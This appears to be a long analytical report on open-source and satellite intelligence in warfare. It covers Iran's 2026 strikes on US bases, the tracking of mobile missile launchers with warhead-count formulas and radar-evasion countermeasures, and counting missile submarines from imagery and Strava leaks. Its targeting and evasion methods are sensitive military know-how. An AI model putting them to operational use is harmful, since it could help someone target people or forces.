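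CNN later found that Russian satellites had passed over several targets shortly before Iran attacked them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly used Russian satellites to target US bases in Middle East*. The timing alone adds little evidence that Iran used the satellites' images, because imaging satellites pass over or near most places every few days. With several in orbit, a pass shortly before a strike is likely even if nobody used the images.

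The strikes on Prince Sultan Air Base show how difficult it is to credit any single source. Iran hit the base at least three times in the first month of the war, and each strike is associated with a different satellite source.

| Strike on Prince Sultan Air Base | Images reported around that time | Who could see them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around 1 March | MizarVision's posts of 24 to 27 February | Anyone |
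| By 14 March | TEE-01B images from 13, 14 and 15 March | Iran |
| 27 March, on an E-3 radar plane | Russian images from a few days earlier, according to Ukraine | Russia, and Iran if Russia shared them |

The table shows only what has become public. Iran may have had all three sources for every strike, as well as agents near the base.

On 17 July an Iranian missile killed three American soldiers in a housing area at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan. The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese sources gave satellite imagery to Iran for strikes on US bases*, summarising the Wall Street Journal, reports that Iran had obtained sharp images of the base from Chinese sources before and after the attack. Officials would not name the companies. Analysts told the Journal that the images were probably only one of several sources of information, and the White House maintained that no outside help had improved Iran's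 ability to hit American targets.

### Public maps, gym reviews and phones

A free online map would have been enough to find many of the buildings Iran hit. In *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran* (2026), Sebastian Vandermeersch of the investigative group Bellingcat examined four large American bases that Iran had attacked. Google Maps labeled buildings inside all four.

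At Camp Buehring in Kuwait, the map labelled the main headquarters, a gym and a self-help facility, and Iran destroyed all three. Vandermeersch checked the headquarters label against a photograph, published by the American military, of soldiers posing in front of the building. The flagpoles and layout in the photograph matched the satellite view. People at the base presumably wrote the gym's online reviews without thinking of them as intelligence, but the reviews indicated when the gym was busiest. Learning that by satellite would have required watching the door for weeks.

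Soldiers had exposed themselves in this way before. In January 2018 an Australian student, Nathan Ruser, noticed that a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava outlined military bases in Syria and Afghanistan, where hardly anyone else was using the app. The routes were harmless individually and revealed the bases only when Strava combined them on one map.

Data that soldiers never meant to publish could be more dangerous. Phone apps collect location data, and brokers sell it. This data could show where people sleep, and unlike a map label, it changes when they move. Vandermeersch cites a May 2026 Reuters report that American officials believed someone was using commercially available location data to target troops in war zones. Their belief does not establish that Iran used phone data in any particular strike.

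The labels at Camp Buehring do not prove that Iran used Google Maps. Vandermeersch started with bases Iran had hit and then looked for labels, so his study cannot show whether Iran hit labelled buildings more often than unlabelled ones. The experts he consulted thought the labels could have helped, but cautioned that Iran had other intelligence.

### What AI labelling could have added

The precision of Iran's strikes is weak evidence that Iran relied on recent images, although CNN reported that such accuracy would have been impossible without Russian satellites. A missile needs only good guidance and the right coordinates to hit a building, and a building's coordinates do not change. Duveiller notes that Iran's strikes were far more accurate in early 2026 than in June 2025, and that some experts credit a switch to China's BeiDou satellite navigation system. Better guidance would have made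 the strikes more precise even if Iran had used old maps.

Recent images matter more for aircraft, air-defence batteries and temporary buildings. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), analysts told the Washington Post in early March that Russian help would be consistent with Iran's attacks on radars, command posts and temporary structures, including the one in Kuwait where six Americans died. MizarVision's posts could have helped Iran in the same way, because they showed which aircraft and air defences were at a base that week.

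The AI labels probably added less than the images did. Suppose Iran wanted to check 20 known bases of 20 square kilometres each. The experienced analysts in the University of Missouri experiment searched about 1,500 square kilometres an hour for air-defence sites. At that pace, all 20 bases would take about 16 minutes. Counting and identifying aircraft is slower, but even at a tenth of that speed one person could finish in under three hours.

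Labels would have been more useful to Iran if it was short of analysts or secure offices. Israel bombed the Iranian Space Agency's main research centre in mid-March, and American strikes damaged Iran's radar and satellite systems. An officer whose workplace had been destroyed could still have opened a labelled post on a phone. AI would save much more work in finding something that had moved, such as a missile-defence battery in a large stretch of desert, than in labelling equipment at a well-known base, as MizarVision did in the Prince Sultan posts.

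The timing of the posts proves little, because Iran would very likely have attacked a base as important as Prince Sultan anyway. If the chance was 95 percent without the posts, they could have raised it by at most five percentage points. A more revealing test would be whether Iran hit labelled aircraft or radars more often than similar ones at the same base that MizarVision had missed. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, or an error rate for the labels. No public evidence shows that an Iranian planner used a particular post to choose a target, or how old the images were when MizarVision published them.

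The timing of the posts also does not match the changes in Iran's accuracy well. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that Iranian strikes often missed militarily significant targets early in the war and became more accurate over the summer. The best-documented posts date from February and March, so something else probably explains much of the improvement. MizarVision plausibly helped Iran keep its target list up to date, but there is little evidence that it made a decisive difference.

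### Bases, parked aircraft and forces that move

The United States could not hide its bases, so it had to defend or empty them. CSIS estimates that by 8 April American forces had fired at least 190 THAAD interceptors (53 percent of the prewar stock) and 1,060 Patriot interceptors (43 percent). Commanders also moved most personnel out of range at the start of the war.

By late April seven Americans had died in strikes on the bases, and more than 400 had been injured. Iran hit many barracks and dining halls, so casualties would almost certainly have been higher if the bases had been full. Cancian and other experts doubted that the damage had significantly limited the American bombing campaign. But the Fifth Fleet's headquarters moved to Florida, and two officials thought American forces might never return to the region's bases in large numbers.

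Moving people out still left some troops exposed to the 17 July attack in Jordan. Iran had struck Muwaffaq Salti earlier that week, causing minor injuries, according to officials cited by the Institute for the Study of War (2026). Troops were still sleeping there when the missile hit their housing area.

Parked aircraft are harder to target than buildings only if someone moves them before an attack. The E-3 that Iran hit on 27 March had repeatedly parked in the same spot on an unprotected taxiway, so even an image several days old could have given Iran the right location. Analysts quoted in IBTimes UK's *US Bases Across Eight Countries Hit, Hundreds of Millions in Damage* blamed "a degree of early-war complacency" for the failure to relocate aircraft. Patriot and THAAD batteries can also move, but they have to stay in place while they defend something, and Iran damaged several.

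Images of a moving ship go out of date much faster. Six hours after an image is taken, a carrier travelling at 30 knots could be anywhere within about 350,000 square kilometres of open sea. Chinese state media say that Chang Guang's satellites can revisit a place up to 40 times a day, or every 36 minutes if the passes are evenly spaced, which would reduce the search area to about 3,500 square kilometres. But only Chang Guang and the customers it serves first would get the images that quickly. Someone who sees an image on social media hours later would have a much larger area to search.

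Some apparent tracking of moving forces depends on signals they transmit themselves. In mid-February MizarVision mapped the route of an Australian frigate, HMAS Toowoomba, on the same day that public ship-tracking data showed it entering the Taiwan Strait. A warship can switch off its transmitter, and then anyone following it needs radar or a chance sighting. Hiding is harder in a narrow waterway such as the Strait of Hormuz, where ships have little choice of route. Hindustan Times' *Chinese satellite intel helped Iran target US bases, track Hormuz ships* (2026) describes a report that Chinese data had improved Iran's tracking of ships there.

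Asked about adversaries sharing intelligence with Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "ultimately we move things around". Moving aircraft offers only limited protection, because they need suitable runways and an opponent with fresh images can check every large airfield in the region. Moving them more often than new images arrive would make them harder to hit, but would leave crews less time to fly missions.

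## Finding and tracking mobile missile launchers

Unlike aircraft, which need runways, mobile missile launchers can use ordinary roads and hide in tunnels, forests or sheds. To disarm a country that relies on such launchers, an attacker must know where nearly all of them are when its weapons arrive, but a photograph of one launcher shows only where it was when the picture was taken.

### Covering the roads with warheads

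An attacker who has only an outdated position for a launcher could compensate by using more warheads. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li Bin of Tsinghua University calculated how many warheads it would take to destroy one launcher for China's DF-31 missile. He assumed that American planners know exactly where the launcher is when a submarine 4,000 kilometres away fires, and that the warheads arrive 14 minutes later.

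In that time a launcher moving at *v* kilometres an hour can travel at most *R* = 0.23*v* kilometres. China then had about 0.17 kilometres of standard road per square kilometre of land, so a circle of radius *R* contains about 0.17π*R*² kilometres of road. A 100-kiloton warhead would destroy a launcher up to *r* = 2.875 kilometres away, so each warhead covers a stretch of road 2*r*, or 5.75 kilometres, long. The number of warheads needed is

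*n* = 0.17π*R*² / 2*r* = 0.0049*v*²

Where roads are very dense, the attacker must cover the whole circle, which Li puts at π*R*² / 2*r*², or 0.01*v*².

| Launcher's speed | Warheads per launcher, average roads | Warheads per launcher, very dense roads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 km/h | 2 | 4 |
| 40 km/h | 8 | 16 |
| 90 km/h | 40 | 80 |

The two lower speeds are the Chinese limits on the poorest class of standard road, in uneven and flat terrain respectively. Li considered 90 kilometres an hour technically challenging for a missile launcher.

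Li expected China to have about 20 of these launchers. Even at 80 warheads each, destroying them all would take 1,600 warheads, and American submarines then carried 1,632 of the 100-kiloton type alone. Li concluded that moving the launchers around would not protect such a small force if the attacker could locate every one first, so China should concentrate on hiding them.

Locating every launcher before striking is the hard part. Li's 14 minutes cover only the warhead's flight, not the time needed to collect an image, recognise the launcher or give the order to fire. His formula also works for older sightings. The attacker needs about 0.093(*vt*)² warheads, where *v* is the launcher's speed in kilometres per hour and *t* is the number of hours between the sighting and the explosion. The table applies this to launchers moving at 40 kilometres an hour on average roads.

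| Age of the sighting at impact | Farthest the launcher could be | Warheads per launcher | Warheads for 20 launchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 minutes | 9 km | 8 | about 160 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 37 | about 740 |
| 1 hour | 40 km | 149 | about 3,000 |
| 2 hours | 80 km | 594 | about 12,000 |

Li counted 3,066 warheads on American submarines and land-based missiles. An attacker relying on hour-old sightings would have to use almost all of those warheads against 20 launchers.

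These figures apply to a launcher that could have turned at any junction. If the attacker knew it was on a road without junctions, they would have only 80 kilometres of road to cover after an hour's driving in either direction, which would take 14 warheads instead of 149. Knowing the route would reduce the number of warheads needed by as much as cutting the age of the sighting from an hour to about 18 minutes. A launcher parked for the night is even easier to hit, provided the attacker knows it hasn't left.

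### How radar picks out a moving vehicle

Optical satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies, so they can't follow launchers continuously. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that these conditions hold over land only about 30 percent of the time. In a year of hourly weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, they found that all four were sunlit and clear at once in less than 1 percent of the hours. Watching a whole force therefore requires radar.

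Standard SAR images work best for stationary objects. To find moving vehicles, engineers use the Doppler effect, a small change in the frequency of a radar wave when it bounces off something moving towards or away from the radar. The change is 2*u*/λ, where *u* is the speed of approach and λ is the wavelength. With a 3-centimetre wave, a launcher driving straight towards the radar at 20 kilometres an hour raises the frequency by about 370 hertz.

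The satellite is also moving, at about 7 kilometres a second, which can change the frequency of echoes from the ground by more than 400,000 hertz. Software has to calculate and remove the change that stationary ground would cause at each point. Moving vehicles then show up as bright dots on a dark background. The operator learns each dot's speed and direction but doesn't get a picture of a missile.

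The method works from space. According to Fetter and Sankaran, Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite has detected cars moving at only 8 kilometres an hour. Li studied a planned American system that would have detected anything approaching or receding faster than 2.4 kilometres an hour, and found several ways a launcher could escape it.

The simplest way for a launcher to evade radar that tracks moving vehicles is to stop, because a parked launcher looks like part of the ground on this radar. The radar can then switch modes and take a still image of the place where it lost the launcher, so stopping offers little protection in the open but much more under cover.

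The radar also cannot detect a launcher driving across its beam, because the launcher is moving neither towards the radar nor away from it. At 20 kilometres an hour, this happens whenever the launcher's direction is within about 7 degrees of a right angle to the beam. Because the satellite keeps moving, the gap in tracking lasts only 36 to 100 seconds, during which the launcher covers 200 to 560 metres. But almost every turn creates such a gap. If the launcher turns at a busy junction, it reappears as one dot among many, and the operator may follow the wrong one.

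Trees, hills and buildings can block the beam altogether. Li considered a launcher 3.1 metres high and 2.5 metres wide, driving 3 metres from a row of three-storey buildings about 10 metres tall. The buildings hide it from any satellite on their side that is lower in the sky than an angle θ, where

tan θ = (10 − 3.1) / (2.5 + 3)

which makes θ about 51 degrees. The radar also can't pick out the launcher from higher than 70 degrees, because the echo from the ground directly below is too strong. That leaves 19 degrees out of the 80.5 between the satellite's lowest useful position and the point overhead, or a 24 percent chance of detection.

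This estimate treats every angle as equally likely, but a satellite spends more of each pass low in the sky, so a single satellite's real chance of detecting the launcher would be lower. But if four satellites passed at different angles and each had an independent 24 percent chance, at least one would detect the launcher about two-thirds of the time.

Li thought the radar would have almost no chance on a road lined with trees, because its short waves do not pass through leaves. Longer waves do, but they generally give a coarser picture.

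Li's most ambitious suggestion is to put a flat-sided metal box over the launcher, so that most of the radar wave bounces away from the satellite. The American plan assumed that a launcher would have a radar cross-section of 10 square metres, in which case 21 satellites would be enough. If the box cut that to 2 square metres, the same coverage would take 50 satellites, and at 0.2 square metres it would take 200. These figures come from calculations rather than tests on a real truck, and the cab would be harder to shield.

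### What continuous tracking would cost

The United States has been trying to build radar satellites to find and track mobile missile launchers since 1998. Li describes Discoverer II, a program for 24 satellites that planners expected to cost about $100 million each and to be working by 2008. Congress ended the program in 2000 because it was unsure of the cost and schedule. The Pentagon then planned a successor, with the first satellite due in 2015.

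By 2007 the cost estimates were far higher. Fetter and Sankaran cite a Congressional Budget Office study that estimated a 21-satellite system would cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, plus $33 billion to $49 billion to operate for 20 years. Even under the most optimistic assumptions, the system could have watched for fairly fast vehicles in a given area only 40 to 67 percent of the time. A launcher could change roads or reach a tunnel in the remaining time.

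The most complete public attempt to combine these problems is *Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MacDonald designed groups of radar satellites and ran many randomised simulations to see how often they would detect launchers. He also modelled the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's position and how an attacker would spread warheads over the areas where launchers might be. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* criticises the wider debate for not explaining how such uncertainty changes as sightings age and new ones come in.

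MacDonald found that tracking mobile launchers would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that the launchers' owners could defeat such a system with cheap countermeasures or ones they already had. In a 2023 talk at Stanford, summarised in CISAC's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), he argued that other researchers implicitly assume that crews operate their launchers badly. He said that simple changes in how crews operate would be enough to keep the launchers safe today.

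MacDonald's price may be out of date, because small satellites have become much cheaper. ICEYE's radar satellites cost $5 million to $10 million each, according to Fetter and Sankaran. But each can search only about a hundredth of the area per orbit that one of the Budget Office's large satellites could. Matching one large satellite would take about a hundred small ones, which would cost $500 million to $1 billion. The Budget Office expected each extra large satellite to cost about $1 billion, so the saving per square kilometre searched is much smaller than the price of a single small satellite suggests.

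A hundred small satellites would pass over the same road far more often than a single large one. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands could provide persistent coverage. Small satellites would still have difficulty detecting slow vehicles, because that generally requires a larger antenna.

American programs have revived since the thesis was written. *Space Force preps infrastructure, operators for target-tracking mission* (Albon, 2025) reported that the US Space Force expected to launch its first satellites for tracking ground vehicles in 2028 and had requested $1 billion for the work in fiscal year 2026. The satellites would partly replace radar aircraft that the Air Force has retired and that could not fly over an opponent's territory in peacetime.

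In July 2026, the nominee to lead the Space Force named tracking moving targets from space as a top priority for deterrence, according to Wolfe's *Space Force Chief Nominee Schiess Counts Moving Target Indication Among Top Priorities* (2026). By September, the service had created its first operational unit for the task, according to Aviation Week's *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches*.

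The largest recent contracts are for tracking aircraft. Wolfe's *SpaceX Gets Nearly $4.2 Billion Nod From Space Force For Initial SB-AMTI* (2026) reports that SpaceX received nearly $4.2 billion in May 2026 for the first satellites. Aviation Week's *Pentagon Awards More Space-Based Airborne Target Tracking Contracts* reports three more contracts, worth $615 million. A satellite that can track a jet may not detect a truck moving at 20 kilometres an hour, because the truck's radar echo differs much less from the ground's. The contracts are therefore better evidence of how much the United States is now willing to spend on tracking from space than of its ability to find launchers.

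If new satellites cut MacDonald's price by nine-tenths, the system would cost tens of billions of dollars, which the United States could afford. The argument would then depend on whether the countermeasures work. Cheaper satellites would be no better at detecting a launcher parked in a tunnel, but more frequent passes would leave crews less time to reach the tunnel.

### Watching North Korea's roads

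North Korea is smaller than China and therefore easier to watch. Lieber and Press (2017, *International Security*) used it to test their argument that concealment is declining. They mapped its roads and calculated how much of the network American and allied sensors could observe from different positions, accounting for mountains that block their view.

| Sensors | Share of North Korean roads observable | Main limit |
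| --- | --- | --- |
| One radar satellite on a suitable pass | 90% on average | It soon drops below the horizon |
| Four drones outside North Korean territory | 54% | Range and mountains |
| Four stealthy drones inside it | 84%, within five minutes' flight | Air defences |
| Both groups of drones together | 97% | Air defences |

Each satellite would make about 2.5 suitable passes a day. If the United States and its closest allies pooled their military and intelligence satellites, the gap between passes could fall to 24 minutes. A launcher could dash between shelters during the gap, but its crew would need to know the satellites' orbits accurately and would have little room for error.

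Even 24 minutes is long by Li's standards. Suppose a satellite detects a launcher just before dropping below the horizon, and the attacker fires 24 minutes later with a weapon that takes 14 minutes to arrive. If the launcher moves at 40 kilometres an hour on roads as dense as China's were in 2007, the attacker would need about 60 warheads. Lieber and Press therefore rely on drones as well. Satellites would search widely and direct the drones to suspicious vehicles, which the drones could follow continuously.

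Observing 97 percent of the roads would not reveal 97 percent of the launchers, because roadside trees and buildings would hide some and others would stay in tunnels. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) puts the number of launchers for North Korea's short- and medium-range missiles at over 200 and predicts more. Many of them probably carry conventional missiles, but an attacker who could not tell which were nuclear would have to find them all. If each of 200 launchers had an independent 97 percent chance of detection, the attacker would miss six on average and would find all of them only about once in 440 attempts. With 20 launchers, it would find them all slightly more than half the time.

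Lieber and Press acknowledge that finding mobile targets remains the biggest obstacle to a disarming strike. But they think the searcher usually has the advantage, because it tends to be richer and the hider has to defeat every kind of sensor at once. Many ways of avoiding one sensor increase exposure to another. Launchers that stay off coastal roads to avoid offshore drones are left with a smaller inland area, which is easier to search. Crews who stop using radios give away less, but an attacker can more easily cut them off from their commanders.

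That reasoning is persuasive for North Korea, which is small, has a long coastline and faces a much richer opponent. It applies less well to China, because drones outside its borders would cover only a small share of its roads and drones inside would face far better air defences. MacDonald and the pair disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because he estimated what it would take to track launchers with satellites alone, while they added drones and chose a country where drones could do much of the tracking.

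### Recognising a launcher

After sensors collect data, someone still has to identify the missile launchers in it. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, Loss (2019) points out that Lieber and Press leave out this step. Their model assumes that analysts will correctly identify any launcher the sensors capture.

The hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud missiles in 1991 shows how badly identification can go wrong. The American-led coalition carried out about 1,500 air strikes against launchers over 43 days. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers and special forces claimed about 20 more, but the official American survey of the air war could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Most of the objects aircraft hit seem to have been decoys, tanker trucks or other vehicles that looked like launchers on sensors.

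Sensors have improved so much since then that some scholars consider the Scud hunt a poor guide to a modern one. American forces also prepared much more thoroughly for the 2003 war. Fifteen intelligence agencies and military commands together mapped likely launch areas, roads and hiding places. But no Scud launchers appeared during that campaign, so it didn't test these preparations.

AI could help analysts sort through large numbers of images and radar tracks. Loss cites a 2018 Reuters report on a secret Pentagon program that uses AI to find hidden nuclear missiles. The program's results are not public, and Loss doubts that software could ever provide the certainty a disarming strike needs. Researchers have few pictures of real launchers and many of other trucks, so a model can score well in training by almost never reporting a launcher. Training on artificial pictures of launchers can instead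 lead the model to mistake similar-looking trucks for launchers.

Image models have improved greatly since 2019, and some now need far fewer examples, so the shortage of pictures is probably less serious. Loss's other objection has held up better. An opponent may save its best disguises for a war, so nobody can test in peacetime how well a model would perform against them. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the Soviet Union worked in the 1980s on a mobile intercontinental missile in a vehicle that looked just like an ordinary articulated lorry. Even perfect image recognition would not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real ones.

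### Phones, cameras and hacked computers

In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Bracken (2020) expects an attacker to find launchers by combining many small contacts with them, which he calls "touchpoints". These include drone video, phone tracking, security cameras, hacked computers and reports from insiders, so the attacker doesn't have to identify a launcher by its appearance. AI would direct the search, extract the target's position and pass it to the weapons. Bracken argues that this combined search is the main change, and that debates about satellites miss it.

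Bracken agrees with the sceptics that satellites alone will not be enough. He compares the hunt to Uber, which combined existing phone networks, digital maps and payment systems into a new service. He expects rapid progress because companies develop most of the technology for ordinary customers.

Such a combination could overcome some of Li's countermeasures. Phone signals pass through trees that block radar, and a camera at a junction could show which way the launcher turned when it vanished from the radar. A hacked maintenance schedule could identify launchers that cannot move, and a stolen movement order might reveal the whole force at once.

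But Bracken describes what these tools could do together without measuring how often they would find a launcher. Their usefulness also depends on access to China's phone networks and road cameras. The Chinese government controls these, so an American agency would have to break in and remain undetected until a war. Soldiers can leave their phones behind, and commanders can send orders by courier. Bracken says governments keep their programs highly secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to confirm or refute his forecast.

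Little of this intelligence would be open-source. Data brokers sell phone locations, but hacking computers, running agents and flying drones into enemy airspace are the work of states. If Bracken is right, mobile launchers may become vulnerable to the United States or China long before a private analyst can track one.

### What open sources can contribute

Commercial satellites take images too infrequently for an outsider to track mobile launchers. Even with every satellite in Morić's combined constellation, an attacker who waited almost two hours between radar passes would need nearly 600 warheads to cover the roads one launcher could have reached in that time.

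Governments that want continuous tracking don't rely on commercial data. The Space Force spent nearly $124 million on commercial space data and services of all kinds from 2023 to 2025, according to *New Report Tracks Space Force Spending on Commercial Data* (Albon, 2026). That is about an eighth of what it requested for ground-tracking satellites in a single year.

Open sources are much better at finding launchers' bases than the launchers themselves. North Korea has about 15 to 20 undeclared missile bases, some possibly abandoned, and CSIS has been documenting them one by one. It published the first detailed open-source study confirming the base at Yongnim, which is 65 kilometres from the Chinese border and probably houses a unit with intermediate-range or intercontinental missiles. CSIS also used commercial images going back to 2003 to show that soldiers had kept another base, Sinpung-dong,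 active and continued to develop it.

Bases do not move, so analysts can study old images of them and compare images from different seasons. They can look for tunnel entrances, shelters tall enough for a launcher, and roads with bends wide enough for one. Images of training grounds such as Jilantai also show how units spread out and what their launch pads look like. With enough images, an analyst could learn which roads a unit normally uses and rule out bridges that could not carry its vehicles.

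Photographs and official documents can narrow the search further if they show that a launcher is so heavy that it needs special roads. Li used pictures of the DF-31 launcher from the internet and the standard width of Chinese trucks to estimate that it was 18 metres long and weighed about 56 tonnes when loaded. He then compared these figures with Chinese road regulations and concluded that the launcher could use ordinary roads, which enlarged the area an attacker would have to search.

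State media also reveal how missile crews operate. Li found a report on the website of Xinhua, China's state news agency, about an exercise in which a missile unit went on patrol after a simulated nuclear attack. Its crews fitted warheads on the fifth day and practised a launch on the eighth. Another article said that launch preparations began at 9:58 a.m. and the launch took place at 10:25. If crews behaved that way in a war, an attacker would have several days to search for launchers before they were ready to fire, and then 27 minutes while a launcher stood still. But an exercise publicised by state media may be partly for show, and newer missiles may need less preparation.

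AI reduces the labor this background work requires. Software can compare years of images of every known base, and a language model can search Chinese or Korean media for descriptions of exercises. The results would help an attacker position drones or decide which roads to watch first. In Li's formula, ruling out half the roads would halve the number of warheads needed.

Published studies of missile bases help some governments more than others. Loss thinks American intelligence almost certainly knows more about North Korea's bases than private analysts do. A government with missiles but few satellites could learn more from such studies. India and Pakistan, for example, are so close that some of each country's missiles could reach the other within minutes, though each could also buy images and search them privately.

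Knowing where the bases are matters most before the launchers leave them. Lieber and Press say that most countries keep mobile missiles in hardened shelters in peacetime and plan to send some of them out in a conflict. Until then, the attacker has a short list of fixed targets, much like silos. According to Bracken, no country has ever sent all its mobile missiles out of their peacetime locations. He considers doing so dangerous because it could provoke the attack that the missiles were sent out to survive.

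Fetter and Sankaran warn that an attacker may not need continuous tracking to exploit this hesitation. If it detected crews preparing to leave, it might see a last chance to destroy the launchers at their bases. Commercial satellites could record some of those preparations, such as open shelter doors or support vehicles lining up outside. But a daily image could easily miss them if crews needed only an hour or two to leave. By the time of the next image, the launchers could be hundreds of kilometres away.

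## Missile submarines in port and at sea

A navy with missile submarines needs to hide both how many are at sea and where they are. Analysts can often work out the number even from free satellite images, because a submarine at a pier is about 170 metres long and in a known place. Finding a submarine after it dives is much harder, and the only country known to have done it regularly used sensors and spies that no private analyst has.

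### Counting submarines at the pier

Gadzhiyevo, near Murmansk, is reportedly the main home port of the Northern Fleet's missile submarines, according to Tearline's *The Ice Curtain*. On 23 February 2022, the day before Russia invaded Ukraine, the European satellite Sentinel-2 photographed the base. Each pixel covered 10 metres, so a submarine appeared about 17 pixels long and just over one pixel wide. Jamie Withorne, in *Using emerging technology for escalation management*, used a sharper 2021 image from Google Earth to learn what to look for, then counted five of the seven missile submarines she considered operational.

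Three days later, a radar image from Sentinel-1, which can see through cloud, suggested that only two submarines were still there. Withorne writes that this many submarines usually leave together only for exercises of Russia's strategic nuclear forces.

The images could not show whether the missing submarines had gone to sea or to another berth nearby. Some of the difference might come from comparing an optical image with a radar image, since a submarine beside a metal pier can be hard to see on radar. If the submarines did sail, their purpose was still unclear, because a navy sends its submarines out both when it fears an attack and when it is preparing to use them.

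Withorne thinks counts of submarines in port can help the public judge nuclear threats. On 24 October 2022, amid Russian talk of a radioactive "dirty bomb", only one or two submarines were in port, which she takes as a sign that the danger was serious. When the threats resumed in March 2023, three or four were in port, which she considers normal, so she gives those threats less weight. But Russia was also holding a nuclear exercise in October, which could by itself explain why so few submarines were in port. The port was full on 23 February 2022, the day before Russia invaded Ukraine, so a full port does not rule out an imminent attack.

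Images from four dates also can't show how often the port empties for ordinary reasons. Software could estimate this by counting submarines in every radar image taken since Sentinel-1 began operating in 2014, including those from the winter weeks when the sun never rises over the base. Sharper images would help identify the submarines. Capella Space says analysts can use its radar image of Gadzhiyevo to measure the submarines and determine their class.

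Open sources can sometimes show when a submarine's voyage began and ended. Roper (2022) reported for the defence publisher Janes that the new missile submarine Knyaz Oleg reached Rybachiy, on Russia's Pacific coast, on 26 September 2022. It had left the Northern Fleet's region around 23 August, and a commercial image showed it at Rybachiy on 28 September. These dates do not show where it was during the five weeks in between.

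The number in port matters because a submarine at a pier is as easy to target as a silo. If five of seven are in port, an attacker who destroys the base has only two left to find. Russia also seems worried about smaller attacks. Commercial images in TWZ's *Russian Nuclear Ballistic Missile Submarines Are Now Cocooned In Nets* (2026) show netting over submarines at Rybachiy, apparently to stop drones.

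### What French submariners' running data exposed

France bases its four missile submarines at Île Longue, near Brest. In January 2025 the newspaper Le Monde reported that crew members had revealed patrol dates through the fitness app Strava. *French submarine crew accidentally leak sensitive information through Strava app* (Nilsson-Julien, 2025) explains that guards made people hand in their phones but overlooked smartwatches. The watches recorded runs inside the base and uploaded them after their owners left. Many of the runners had public profiles under their real names.

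Finding such people did not require AI. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, Le Monde's reporters identified presidential bodyguards for a related investigation by logging a fake run in a chosen place on Strava, which then showed them who else ran there.

The best example is in NDTV's *Strava Fitness App Leads To Massive Security Breach On French Nuclear Submarines*. One officer recorded a run on 3 February 2023 and nothing more until 25 March. Two colleagues recorded nothing between the same dates, so all three had probably been on the same submarine. The matching gaps are good evidence of a voyage, although some details are doubtful. The gap is 50 days, but on his return the officer complained of more than two and a half months aboard. NDTV also says that he made 16 runs along the docks, whereas France 24's *StravaLeaks* says that 16 submariners were involved.

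Some press accounts went further and said the app had exposed the submarines' positions. The armed forces ministry rejected this in March 2025 in its reply to *Strava*, a written question by the deputy Philippe Gosselin. It said the data could be used at most to estimate afterwards when a submarine had moved, not to tell whether it was on patrol, on trials or in training, let alone its route. The ministry had a motive to play down the leak, but it was right about the route, because a watch can't receive satellite positioning signals deep underwater.

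"After the event" could still mean early in a patrol. A sailor who runs on a random third of days has about a 6 percent chance of not running in a given week. If three such sailors run independently of one another, all three will go a whole week without running only about once in 5,000 weeks. Someone watching their accounts could therefore suspect a departure within about a week, although shared leave or a training course would look the same.

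France has kept at least one missile submarine at sea since 1972, so the leak did not reveal whether its deterrent was on patrol. The same app revealed much more about a surface ship in 2026, when Le Monde used a sailor's run to locate a French aircraft carrier, according to Gizmodo's *Strava's Fitness App Exposed the Real-Time Location of a French Aircraft Carrier*. A satellite image taken about an hour later showed the ship roughly 6 kilometres away.

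### Searching a sea

Satellites can detect a submarine on the surface. TWZ's *Russian Submarine Surfaced Beside Huge Hole Blown Open In The Ice* (2021) reports that a commercial satellite photographed a Russian submarine that had surfaced through the Arctic ice that year. But seawater absorbs radar waves within about a centimetre and scatters and absorbs light over tens of metres. Sound travels much farther, so navies mostly hunt submarines by listening.

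The most detailed recent public analysis is by Tom Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*. He points out that a searcher who sweeps a sea in parallel strips can be sure of finding a stationary target, but a moving one may slip into a strip already searched. The usual formula for the chance of finding it within time *t* is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*wvt*/*A*)

where *w* is the width of the strip the searcher can hear across, *v* is the searcher's speed and *A* is the area. Reaching a 95 percent chance takes three times as long as one complete sweep, and 99 percent takes more than four times as long.

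A hunting submarine that could hear its target from 5 kilometres away while moving at 10 kilometres an hour would search 100 square kilometres an hour. At that rate, one sweep of a million square kilometres, an area somewhat smaller than the Barents Sea, would take about 14 months. Reaching a 95 percent chance of finding the target would take almost three and a half years, or about four months with ten hunters. American missile submarines are even harder to find because they can use tens of millions of square kilometres.

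The formula assumes that the hunter never mistakes anything else for a submarine. But sonar software classifies sounds as targets or noise thousands or millions of times an hour, with the same trade-off between false alarms and missed targets as software that searches satellite images. Tracking software may also join false alarms into convincing but imaginary routes. Stefanick notes that above a certain density of false alarms, the software can lose the real target even with unlimited computing power.

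### Proposed ways to detect submarines

**Listening.** A submarine's speed strongly affects how far away sonar can detect its sound. Stefanick cites a 2021 study in which Chinese naval researchers estimated how well American equipment could detect the sound of Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a passage into the Pacific about 250 kilometres wide.

| Equipment | Range against a slow submarine | Range against a fast submarine |
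| --- | --- | --- |
| Array towed by a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Large array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

Covering the strait against a slow submarine would take two seabed arrays at the longest of these detection ranges and 25 at the shortest. Elsewhere, in the deep South China Sea, background noise can change by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Simulations of the North Atlantic and western Pacific in the 2024 study *Climate change and military power* suggest that warming is shortening detection ranges in most areas.

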